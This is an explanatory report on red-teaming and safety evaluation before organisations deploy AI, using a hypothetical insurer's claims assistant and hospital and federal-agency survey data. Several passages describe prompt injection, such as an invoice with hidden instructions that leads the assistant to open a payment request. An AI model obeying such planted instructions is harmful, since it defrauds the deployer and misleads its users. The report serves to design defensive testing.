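# Red-Teaming and Safety Evaluation Before Organisations Deploy AI

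## What an organisation decides when it deploys an AI system

Deploying an AI system means using it for real tasks, where its mistakes affect people. Most such systems now contain a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that writes replies to the text it receives. The model can give different answers to the same question, and nobody can list in advance everything a customer might type. Engineers can check ordinary software by confirming that each input gives the specified output, but that check covers only a small part of what a system with a language model will do. Someone therefore has to decide from incomplete evidence whether the system is safe and good enough to use.

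A hypothetical insurer wants an AI assistant for household claims. The assistant reads the documents customers upload (repair invoices, police reports), answers questions about their cover, and can open a payment request in the insurer's claims software. The insurer expects 20,000 conversations a month. At that volume, an error in one conversation per thousand would affect 20 conversations a month, and some of those errors will involve money.

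### Who decides, and what each can test

Up to three organisations make a release decision about the same model. The developer trains the model and decides whether to offer it at all. A product company builds a claims assistant on the model and decides whether to sell it. An insurer buys the assistant and decides whether to let customers use it. An insurer that builds its own assistant also takes on the product company's decision. In both cases, the insurer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use.

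The developer can test versions of the model that no outsider sees, and can retrain the model when a test goes badly, but it can't test every use. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's in-house AI testers, points out that the same model could serve as a creative writing assistant or summarise patient records, where much more is at stake. The developer also doesn't know the insurer's policy wording or customers.

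The product company controls the instructions the model receives, the data it can look up and the actions it can take, so it can test them together. It usually reaches the model only through the developer's paid service and can't inspect the model's internals. The developer's rules may also restrict how the company attacks its own product. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and the circumvention of safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) and prompt injection (slipping instructions into text the model reads) without prior authorisation. The wording doesn't make clear how far these bans apply to a company's tests of its own product. OpenAI elsewhere allows model evaluation and benchmarking, and Anthropic's ban on hacking has an exception for security tests on systems the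 tester owns. A company that plans to attack its own assistant would be wise to get written permission first.

The insurer knows claims work best, and it can test the assistant by running old claims through it and comparing the answers with its adjusters' decisions. As a buyer, though, it has the least access to the system. Unless the contract provides for it, the insurer may not see the assistant's instructions or learn when the vendor changes the model version. For anything it can't test itself, it has to ask the vendor for evidence and judge how far that evidence applies to household claims.

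The developers' contracts leave this judgement to the customer. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate and appropriate for its use. Anthropic's *Vertex Commercial Terms* (2024) give the customer the same duty, including deciding where a human should review the output. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract, offer the service "as is", with no promise that content will be accurate. These terms bind whoever signs with the developer, which for a finished tool is normally the product company. Whether the insurer gets better terms depends on what it negotiates with its vendor.

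The usage rules also settle part of the insurer's design. If the assistant runs on one of Anthropic's models, a qualified person with authority to change its recommendations must review any that determine the outcome of a claim before the insurer acts on them. Anthropic makes an exception for paying a claim in full, where the law permits, but not for paying a reduced amount. OpenAI bars automating high-stakes actions in insurance without human review and lists no exception for decisions that favour the customer. An assistant that opens a payment request for an adjuster to approve looks acceptable under both policies. One that rejects claims by itself breaks both, and one that pays small claims in full by itself might be allowed on Anthropic's models but not on OpenAI's.

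### Stages and options

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies report their use of AI, applies the same stages to bought and home-built systems. Under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), a use of AI is in pre-deployment while the agency is developing or acquiring it, in pilot while it runs in a limited capacity, deployed once it actively supports the agency's work, and retired after the agency stops using it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) divides a system's life into seven stages, starting with "inception", when a team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Buyers should ask this too, but they have often stopped asking by the time a vendor is giving demonstrations.

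At each stage the organisation can release the system, release it with limits, hold it, or drop it. For the insurer, release at the pre-deployment stage would normally mean a pilot, a period of limited real use before the decision on full rollout. Limits could mean that the assistant answers questions but can't open payment requests, or that only staff see its drafts. A hold makes sense when the organisation has a specific defect to fix and a test to repeat. The organisation has the same options after rollout, but holding then means switching off a service that customers rely on, and dropping the system may mean rehiring people. Refusing release is least disruptive before the pilot, but the insurer also knows least about the system at that point.

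For high-impact uses, OMB asks agencies whether they have done pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment and an independent review, and whether they have monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal process. It requires answers only for fully deployed uses, which seems too late for an insurer, since its pilots involve real customers. The federal rules also let an agency use a particular system without a required safeguard if its chief AI officer waives the requirement. The waiver requires a written determination giving the reason, a report to OMB within 30 days and, in most cases, a public summary.

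### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence can inform these decisions.

| Evidence | What it involves | Question | In the insurer's case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | A fixed public set of test questions used to compare models | Which model is better at this sort of task in general? | Scores on public document-reading questions |
| Product-level evaluation | Testing the whole system (model, instructions, data, interface and users) on the task it will do | How often does this system get our work right? | Answers on past claims, compared with adjusters' decisions |
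| Red teaming | Deliberately trying to make the system fail or cause harm | Can it fail in a way that matters, and how? | A forged invoice with hidden instructions |
| Human review | People reading outputs and judging them | Is this answer right? | Adjusters checking drafts before customers see them |
| Pilot | Limited real use | What happens when real customers and staff use it? | One region for two months |
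| Monitoring | Checks that continue after release | Does it still work as it did when we approved it? | A weekly sample of conversations, plus complaints |

Vendors usually have benchmark scores, but these are less useful to a deployer than they look. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) note in *Reality Check* that most benchmarks for generative AI score single questions and answers, and that test material can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Their larger objection is that a benchmark can't capture what people do with an answer. If an AI system wrongly tells a customer that their insurance policy covers water damage, the customer may hire a plumber and be left with the bill. A score for document reading doesn't measure that harm.

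### Where red teaming comes from

Red-teaming is much older than AI. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Defense Department set up formal red teams to challenge its own assumptions, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers red-teaming methods.

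Computer security adopted the attacking part of red-teaming. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators try to break into classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Microsoft established its AI red team in 2018, when the work was mostly finding conventional security flaws and inputs crafted to fool classifiers. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but within a year DEF CON, a hacker conference, had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. By October 2024 Bullwinkel and colleagues had tested more than 100 products.

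*Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, uses the term broadly to include security testing, audits for discrimination and searches for harmful content. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cybersecurity and argues that security teams should absorb its expertise. Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost the military practice of questioning the plan, since most AI red teams attack a finished model. Their criticism matters for deployers. The insurer's worst mistake might be letting the assistant open payment requests at all, and a tester who only types adversarial prompts into the model is unlikely to raise that.

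### Whether a failure can happen, and how often it does

Suppose a tester uploads an invoice that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to treat the claim as approved, and the assistant opens a payment request. (Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar attack on an email assistant, in which a scammer's message contains hidden instructions to output a malicious link.) The insurer now knows that the attack can work, but not how many of its 20,000 monthly conversations will include a successful one, because the tester chose the attack for its chance of success and nobody knows how many customers will try it.

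Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accept this use of red teaming, which they call an "existence proof". They object to treating the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the failure sought, as a general measure of safety. If 30 out of 100 attempts succeed, that result describes only those 100 attempts. Different attackers, more tries per attack or a stricter judge of success would give a different rate for the same system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a hundred probes from an expert who adapts each one to the last reply count as a single trial.

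To estimate how often failures happen, the insurer needs test cases that resemble its own traffic, such as a random sample of past customer questions. If the assistant gets 12 of 600 wrong, the error rate is about 2 percent, or 400 conversations a month. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 200 and 700.

A test with no failures is easier to misread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that when a red team finds no risks, the risks may still be high, particularly if the team had little access or few resources. For a representative sample, this uncertainty can be quantified. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n*. Kaur applies this rule, which dates from 1983, to a well-known set of 520 harmful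 prompts and finds that, with zero failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.57 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At the insurer's volume, that is up to about 115 conversations a month.

Whether one observed failure outweighs a clean test depends on what the organisation wants to know. If it wants to know whether the system can produce the failure at all, a reproduced failure nearly settles the matter, and a clean run adds almost nothing. If it wants to know how often the failure occurs, a clean test can carry more evidence. Kaur compares a suspected failure rate with half that rate. If the suspected rate is 1 percent, 520 clean results carry about 1.4 times as much evidence as 520 results with a single failure. If the suspected rate is below about one in 750, the results with the single failure carry more.

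The upper bound also holds only for traffic like the test cases. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble what attackers write. But it suggests that if an insurer's staff write 500 tidy test questions themselves, as they plan to, the questions may not resemble what its customers send, which includes blurred scans and messages that ask about three things at once.

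### Quality, measure and pass mark

These numbers are meaningful only once someone has defined what counts as a failure. The insurer cares about a quality, such as whether customers get correct answers about their cover. It needs a measure of that quality, such as the share of 600 sampled answers that two adjusters mark as consistent with the policy. It also needs to set a pass mark in advance, perhaps 98 percent, that the assistant must reach before release.

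A measure can be precise without capturing the quality it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A more realistic example is equating safety with refusal, which is common in jailbreaking research. A claims assistant that refused every question would score perfectly on refusal but would not help a customer whose kitchen had flooded. Even a sensible measure can give wrong results if the people or programs applying it make errors. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite found that automatic judges frequently mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

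An organisation has to decide how much harm to accept when it sets a pass mark, because test results can't determine this. Schwartz and colleagues observe that benchmarks inform minimum thresholds but rarely define "adequate" performance in a given setting. At one answer per conversation, a pass mark of 98 percent allows the insurer's assistant 400 wrong answers a month. That may be tolerable for errors about office opening hours, but not for telling families they have flood cover when they don't, so the insurer probably needs separate pass marks for different kinds of error. It should also write them down before the test, because a team that has seen a score of 97 percent will find it easy to argue that 97 is enough.

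## How many organisations test before rollout

In the best surveys, most organisations report checking at least some of their AI systems, and fewer report checking most of them. The number that red-team their systems, deliberately trying to break them, is unknown because neither the main survey of US hospitals nor the register of US federal agencies' AI has a separate question on it. The nearest figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), in which 64 percent of organisations reported a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. That process could be a red-team exercise or a questionnaire sent to the vendor.

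### US hospitals

The firmest figures come from US hospitals. The American Hospital Association, a trade body, runs a federally funded survey of their information technology every year, and asks for the person who knows most about it at each hospital to respond. About half of hospitals reply (51 percent in 2024), and analysts weight the answers to make up for the kinds of hospital that reply less often. The published results on testing cover predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission. These results are a guide to how organisations behave when they buy AI, but not to how they test chatbots.

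In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65 percent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent evaluated their models for accuracy and 44 percent for bias, meaning whether a model works less well for some groups of patients (McDill 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*). These figures count only checks on a hospital's own data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, so they exclude a vendor's tests on other hospitals' patients.

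*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), separates hospitals that check all or most of their models from those that check some or a few.

| Check on the hospital's own data | At least a few models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
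| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals checking at least a few models for accuracy barely changed from 2023 to 2024. The gap between Nong's 61 percent and the 82 percent for 2024 almost certainly doesn't reflect a jump in testing. Nong's two figures are very close to the 2023 figures for checking all or most models, so they seem to use that stricter count. Hospitals that were already checking did become more thorough, especially about bias.

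Very few hospitals report that they haven't checked any of their models. In 2024, about 3 percent of respondents said none had been checked for accuracy, and 15 percent didn't know. For bias, about 5 percent said none had been checked, and 21 percent didn't know. Only 3 percent reported that nobody was accountable for evaluating models, and three-quarters named more than one body or person. So at roughly one hospital in ten, somebody is accountable for evaluating the models, but the survey respondent doesn't know whether they have been checked for accuracy.

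A bigger problem for measuring testing before rollout is that the question didn't specify when the testing took place. The association asked what share of models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", so a hospital that switched on a sepsis alert in 2021 and first checked it in 2024 could truthfully count the alert as evaluated. The 2024 questionnaire has a separate line for monitoring after launch, so some respondents probably took the accuracy line to mean a check before launch, but the wording didn't require that reading.

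Hospitals with more money and in-house skill are more likely to test their AI models. In 2024, 76 percent of hospitals in multi-hospital systems checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41 percent of independent hospitals, slightly lower than the independent hospitals' figure the year before. Nong and colleagues found local checks more common at hospitals that build their own models, probably because building and testing a model take similar expertise. *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, lists the reasons the researchers suggested for why other hospitals don't test: cost, too little technical capacity, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm, and a belief that testing isn't required. These are guesses, because the survey had no question about reasons.

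Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report local checks than hospitals that used them to automate billing. The researchers thought this might reflect a mistaken belief that administrative tools are less risky. This matters for the insurer because it is buying its claims assistant, which is also an administrative tool, from an outside supplier.

### Testing and the speed of adoption

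*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) provides some evidence on whether thorough testing leaves an organisation behind in adopting AI. It covers three checks on predictive models (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) and counts a hospital as doing a check only if the hospital applied it to most or all of its models. It compares three groups of hospitals: the 31.5 percent that already had generative AI in their patient-records software in 2024, the 24.7 percent that planned to add it within a year, and the rest.

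Of the hospitals that did all three checks, 40 percent already used generative AI, compared with 61 percent of those that did only one. Differences in size, ownership, software vendor and other characteristics explain some of that gap. Everson and colleagues adjusted for these differences and looked only at hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year. They found that hospitals that did all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using it already (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6). They suggest that these hospitals have the technical capacity to adopt generative AI but want stronger evidence first.

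But the hospitals that did none of the checks were the slowest to adopt generative AI. Only 28 percent used it, and 52 percent neither used it nor planned to within a year. The hospitals with a single check are also an odd comparison group, since they make up only a tenth of those using predictive models. About 80 percent of the thorough hospitals either used generative AI or expected to within a year, almost the same share as among the hospitals with one check. A survey taken at one moment can't establish whether testing slowed the thorough hospitals down, but if it did, the delay looks like about a year.

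Hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 percent used it in 2025, which it describes as more than double the 2024 rate. But the 2024 figure covers only AI built into patient-records software. By that measure, use rose from 32 percent to 61 percent, slightly above the 56 percent of hospitals that had been using it or planning to. About a third of hospitals had a chatbot for patients, the closest thing in these data to a claims assistant, and 83 percent of those hospitals got it entirely from sources other than their records vendor.

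It is still unclear how many hospitals tested these tools. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes a question on what share of generative AI tools a hospital has evaluated on its own data. Richwine and colleagues used that survey, but they report adoption, not testing. The latest version of the survey (American Hospital Association, 2026) keeps the question and adds AI agents, which complete tasks autonomously, to the kinds of AI that hospitals can report. It still has no question on adversarial testing. Its example of accuracy for generative AI is "usefulness of generated text", which is a strange choice because a discharge summary can save a doctor time and still contain the wrong dose.

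### US federal agencies

The US government publishes a register of the AI uses that agencies report to the Office of Management and Budget. It includes AI embedded in other software, but the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community are exempt. The 2025 register lists 3,611 uses. Agencies designated 445 of them as high-impact, which means they must be tested and independently reviewed. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

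AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* is an outside tally of OMB's file, rebuilt in August 2026. Agencies reported that pre-deployment testing was in place for 45 of the 445 high-impact AI uses and in progress for 82. Independent review was in place for 37 and in progress for 90. Agencies gave no answer on either for the remaining 318.

So agencies report established testing for 10 percent of their high-impact uses and established independent review for 8 percent. If the blanks are left out, the shares are 35 and 29 percent of the 127 uses with an answer. Which denominator is fairer depends on what the blanks mean, and AI Analytics rightly warns that a blank isn't a "no". (Its introduction describes roughly seven in ten *agencies* as silent, but the table counts uses.)

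Many of the blanks probably don't represent untested systems in service, since OMB requires answers only for deployed uses. In April 2026 Veterans Affairs had 90 deployed high-impact uses, so about 125 of its 215 needed no answer. The Justice and Homeland Security departments have another 169 entries. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that neither had posted an updated inventory after the April deadline for putting the safeguards in place. If all of these entries are blank, they account for 294 of the 318 blanks. The totals fit that explanation, but confirming it would take a row-by-row count. It also offers little reassurance about Homeland Security, which already uses a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify on people its agents photograph.

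The 82 uses with testing "in progress" are harder to excuse because, by the same rule, some of these systems were probably already handling real cases while the agency was still running its pre-deployment tests.

Agencies had to put the safeguards in place by the April deadline or end the use. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. This is the clearest sign in these data that a testing requirement can lead an agency to withdraw a system. FedScoop doesn't report the reason for the withdrawals, and the department may have found faults or run out of time to do the work.

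An agency can fill in an inventory field without having finished the work. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as not completed. Few agencies have used waivers, but the Energy Department waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

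An agency can also remove the duty to test a system by relabelling it from high-impact to not high-impact. In their April updates, the Energy Department did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. Either agency may have been right about the risk. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses across government that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Many agencies argued that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision, a definition that Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, pointed out that AI often informs a person who then decides, which makes its share of the decision hard to judge.

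A forged invoice could still get through at the insurer if the adjuster trusts the payment request that the assistant opens. But if the insurer's policy requires a red-team exercise only for AI that decides claims, someone will again argue that the assistant is exempt because it only opens the request and an adjuster approves it.

### Security assessments

The World Economic Forum's security survey specifies assessment before deployment, which the hospital survey does not. The share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools rose from 37 percent in the 2025 edition to 64 percent in the 2026 edition. In the 2026 edition, 40 percent reviewed their tools periodically, 24 percent assessed them once, and about a third had no process.

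A 27-point rise in one year is very large. Some of it is probably real, since 87 percent of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, which is a reason to start checking. But writing a process takes much less effort than running a good test, and security managers may also have become less willing to admit that they have no process. The survey can't separate these explanations.

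The split between periodic and one-off checks is more useful to a deployer than the total. If the insurer's vendor moves the assistant to a new model version in March, an assessment from January describes a system that customers no longer use. The 40 percent is therefore a better estimate than the total of how many organisations have a security check that could cover changes to their tools.

Security failures are also only some of what can go wrong. A wrong answer about flood damage involves no attacker or data leak, so the assistant could pass a security review without anyone asking it about insurance cover.

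### Why the figures differ so much

These results run from 10 percent to 82 percent, and they are mostly answers to different questions.

| Source | Whose AI | What counts as a yes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chang and colleagues, 2024 data | Hospitals using predictive models | An accuracy check on at least a few models | 82% |
| Chang and colleagues, 2024 data | Hospitals using predictive models | An accuracy check on all or most models | 71% |
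| World Economic Forum, 2026 edition | Organisations in many countries | A process to assess AI security before deployment | 64% |
| McDill, 2023 data | Hospitals using predictive models | An accuracy check, apparently on all or most models | 61% |
| Everson and colleagues, 2024 data | Hospitals using predictive models | Accuracy, bias and monitoring checks, each on most or all models | 47% |
| AI Analytics, 2025 register | High-impact uses at federal agencies | Pre-deployment testing reported as in place | 10% |

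Much of the spread comes from whether researchers count organisations or systems. If 100 companies each had ten AI tools and tested one of them, a survey would show that 100 percent of companies test their AI, while a register of tools would show that 10 percent of tools are tested. The federal figure is a share of systems and all the others are shares of organisations, so the federal figure would be lower even if agencies and hospitals behaved identically.

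When a hospital chain makes one decision for all its sites, the data count that decision once for each hospital that replies. Chang and colleagues think such decisions explain part of the large year-to-year changes in which AI products hospitals use. Similarly, decisions at a few head offices could raise the reported rate of testing by several points.

The respondents also have different reasons to look good. Analysts publish the survey answers of hospital technology chiefs as totals. A federal agency publishes its answers under its own name, where journalists can compare them with its spokespeople's statements, and it may prefer to leave an entry blank rather than publish an embarrassing one. AI Analytics describes its register as a record of agencies' claims, not an audit, and the same is true of the surveys.

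Companies that sell AI testing or security tools have an interest in these numbers too. If a salesperson shows the insurer a chart of how few companies do red teaming, the insurer should ask who was in the sample, because a seller's customers and contacts aren't a cross-section of insurers. It should also ask for the exact question. A company could answer yes to "Do you red-team your AI?" whether it hired specialists for six weeks or had two colleagues spend an afternoon typing rude messages into a chatbot. The seller can use a low figure to argue that there is a dangerous gap, or a high one to argue that the insurer has fallen behind, so neither should carry much weight without the wording.

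### What the surveys don't measure

None of these surveys or registers measures how good the tests were. Suppose two hospitals each report an accuracy check, one on 20 past cases and the other on 2,000, and neither finds an error. The surveys and registers would record both hospitals the same way. But by the calculation for clean tests in the previous section, the true error rate could be as high as 14 percent at the first hospital and only about 0.15 percent at the second. At the insurer's volume, those rates would mean 2,800 and 30 bad conversations a month.

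The data also don't show where the test cases came from, whether anyone set a pass mark beforehand, or whether the testers had a stake in the launch. They don't show how often tests led organisations to delay or cancel a rollout either, which would be a fairly good sign of how seriously they take the results. The closest evidence is the four withdrawn uses at Veterans Affairs, but the reason for withdrawing them isn't public. Friedler told FedScoop that the department's 2025 entries contain less detail about managing risk than its 2024 entries.

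The figures of 64 percent of organisations with a security process and 71 percent of hospitals that check most of their models are a poor standard for the insurer to aim for. The insurer would learn more from another insurer that has launched a similar assistant and will share how many test cases it ran, how it chose them, what it tried to break and what it fixed before customers saw the system.

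## Choosing what to test and setting the pass mark

A claims assistant could fail in far more ways than the insurer has time to test. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit arm of a Singapore government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each testing firm had to test a whole application that was live or about to go live. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes applications in ten industries, including banking and healthcare. A brochure on the pilot lists a European insurer among the collaborators (AI Verify Foundation, 2025).

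The AI Verify Foundation reports that participants found it easy to run tests and compute numbers but hard to know which tests to run and how to interpret the results, partly because so much could go wrong. Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it and tested only some of them in the time available. Most were interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use, and unsafe content. They rarely used public benchmarks, except to check customer-facing applications for unsafe content, and no one had the right test data ready.

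Seventeen applications is a small group, and the foundation wants to build a market for outside testing. The pilot's report also doesn't establish whether the risks participants chose later caused trouble. But these organisations struggled to choose even with specialists' help, so an insurer working alone should set aside time for this decision.

### From a description to a list of harms

The insurer should start by describing what the assistant is for and who will use it. "Answers questions about household claims" is too vague to test. A better description would say that customers are often upset, that many write from a phone and some in limited English, and that they upload blurred photographs of invoices. It would list what the assistant can read and do, and what it isn't for, such as car claims. It should also include people who might misuse the assistant, such as a fraudster with a forged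 invoice or an ex-partner who knows the policy number.

The team then lists who could be harmed and how. Customers go first on the list, but a claim file may also hold details about other people, such as a neighbour whose bath overflowed. Adjusters and complaints staff should help write the list because they know how claims go wrong now, and old complaints are also a good source.

Next, the team ranks the harms by severity and likelihood. Many organisations score both from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, so a rare disaster can score the same as a daily nuisance. The likelihood scores are also guesses at this stage, and for attacks they depend on what attackers decide to try. It seems safer to test for every severe harm, however unlikely, and use likelihood to rank the rest.

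The team turns each remaining harm into a requirement that states what the system must or must never do. It then sets a test and a pass mark for each requirement.

### Hazard analysis

Brainstorming tends to miss harms that arise from interactions between parts of a system. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed for complex systems such as aircraft, is designed to find them. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as intended.

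The analysis has four steps. First, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the situations, called hazards, that could lead to them. Second, it diagrams who controls what and what information each controller gets back. Third, it asks how each controller's actions could be unsafe. Fourth, it works out what might cause those actions to be unsafe.

For the insurer, one loss is money paid on a false claim, and the hazard is an approved payment without a valid claim. In the diagram, the customer sends documents to the assistant, the assistant opens a payment request in the claims software, and an adjuster approves it. The diagram also includes the vendor, because the vendor can change the model.

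STPA has a standard set of questions for the third step. For the payment request, they are:

- Could the assistant open a request when it shouldn't?
- Could it fail to open one when it should, leaving a family to pay for their own hotel?
- Could it open one too early, too late or in the wrong order, such as before the police report arrives?
- Could the action stop too soon or go on too long? (This matters more for a car's brakes than for a payment request.)

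The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. A forged invoice might contain hidden instructions. Or the assistant might misread a genuine invoice, and the adjuster might approve the payment request because the previous 200 were fine and the screen shows only the assistant's summary. In that second case, a test of the model alone would miss the adjuster's mistake. The remedy might be to show the adjuster the original invoice, or not to let the assistant open payment requests at all.

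STPA suits the assistant's actions better than its words. The assistant can take only a few actions, so a team can examine each one, but nobody can list every misleading sentence it might write. To test its advice about cover, the team still needs a large sample of real questions.

### Four harms and their pass marks

IMDA, the agency that owns the AI Verify Foundation, publishes a Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit's first step is to identify the relevant risks and set thresholds. According to the Foundation's *What's next?*, the draft kit covered four risks: hallucination (made-up content), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. The insurer's four main harms closely match these, but its tests have to be specific to household claims.

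| Harm | Test | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong coverage advice | 600 past customer questions, chosen at random; two adjusters compare each answer with the policy | At most 6 wrong answers, and none that promises cover the customer doesn't have |
| Leaked personal data | 300 attempts, from one test customer's account, to get another customer's details | No attempt succeeds |
| Unauthorised payment request | 300 altered documents, including invoices with hidden instructions, and 600 ordinary claims | The assistant opens no request without a matching claim and the customer's confirmation |
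| Abusive or discriminatory replies | 300 hostile messages, and 300 pairs of claims that differ only in the customer's name or fluency in English | No abusive reply; advice differs within pairs no more often than when testers send the same message twice |

The first pass mark depends on how much harm the insurer will accept. Suppose it will tolerate wrong answers in at most 2 percent of conversations, or 400 a month. An assistant with exactly that error rate would average 12 errors in 600 conversations, so a pass mark of 12 or fewer errors would let it through more than half the time. With a pass mark of 6, it would pass only about 4 percent of the time, but a better assistant, with a true error rate of 1 percent, would fail about four times in ten. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of mistake.

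False promises of cover need a stricter limit. If a test of 600 answers finds none, there could still be up to 100 a month by the 3/*n* rule. If the insurer can accept only 20 a month, it needs to test about 3,000 answers and find no false promises. Marking them would take 300 hours in total, with two adjusters each spending three minutes per answer. It might be cheaper to have the assistant send every question about flood cover to a person.

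Since a clean result on the attack tests doesn't give a failure rate, the insurer should rely mainly on restrictions outside the model. If the claims software is built never to return another customer's file, whatever the assistant requests, engineers can check that restriction with ordinary software tests. The insurer can then use the 300 attempts to look for ways around it.

The paired claims need a baseline because the model can answer the same message differently on different days. If the advice changes in 9 of 300 repeated messages but in 30 of 300 pairs with different names, the names are probably affecting the advice.

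These numbers are for one invented insurer, and another insurer could reasonably choose different ones. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on experts in genome editing and nanoscience, where risk thresholds are also hard to define without a specific use in mind.

### Making "helpful" measurable

The insurer also wants the assistant to be helpful, and without a test for that, an assistant could pass most of the tests above by sending everyone to a call centre. The team can begin with real cases. A customer with a burst pipe needs to know whether the policy pays for an emergency plumber, what to photograph before the plumber starts, and when someone will call. From cases like this, adjusters can write questions with yes or no answers:

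- Did the reply answer the question the customer asked?
- Did it give the right next step?
- Did it hand the customer to a person when it couldn't answer?
- Did it avoid asking for a document the customer had already uploaded?

Two adjusters then mark the same 50 replies separately. If they often disagree on a question, its wording is probably too loose, and they should rewrite it before anyone marks the real test.

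Managers can use the same checklist to set a pass mark. If the insurer's own staff met every item in 85 percent of past conversations, 85 percent is a sensible starting point for the assistant. Managers might accept a lower mark from a service that is available overnight, but they should decide this openly and before they see the assistant's score.

### Why the pass mark comes before the results

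Suppose the assistant gets 9 of the 600 coverage questions wrong two weeks before launch. Someone will point out that 98.5 percent is an excellent score and suggest allowing 10 errors. Someone else will review the nine errors and decide that two of the questions were ambiguous and a third error was the customer's fault, but nobody will check whether any of the 591 answers marked correct were graded too generously. The team could also drop blurred scans from the test because the vendor plans to fix them in the spring.

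An assistant can also pass without improving if the team reruns the test. An assistant at the 2 percent limit has about a 4 percent chance of passing one test, but if the team draws five fresh samples and keeps the best result, the chance rises to about 20 percent. Retesting on the same 600 questions is worse, because the vendor can fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

To prevent this, the insurer should write down the pass mark, the sampling method, the marking rules and the number of attempts allowed, and have the head of claims sign and date them. If the team has a good reason to change the pass mark, such as discovering that the adjusters were using an outdated policy, it should record the change and the reason, then test again on fresh questions.

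### What a developer's system card can settle

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and known weaknesses. The insurer should first check whether the card covers the version its vendor uses. It can then use the card to decide what to attack. If the developer found that instructions hidden in documents sometimes work, the insurer should put more effort into testing with forged invoices.

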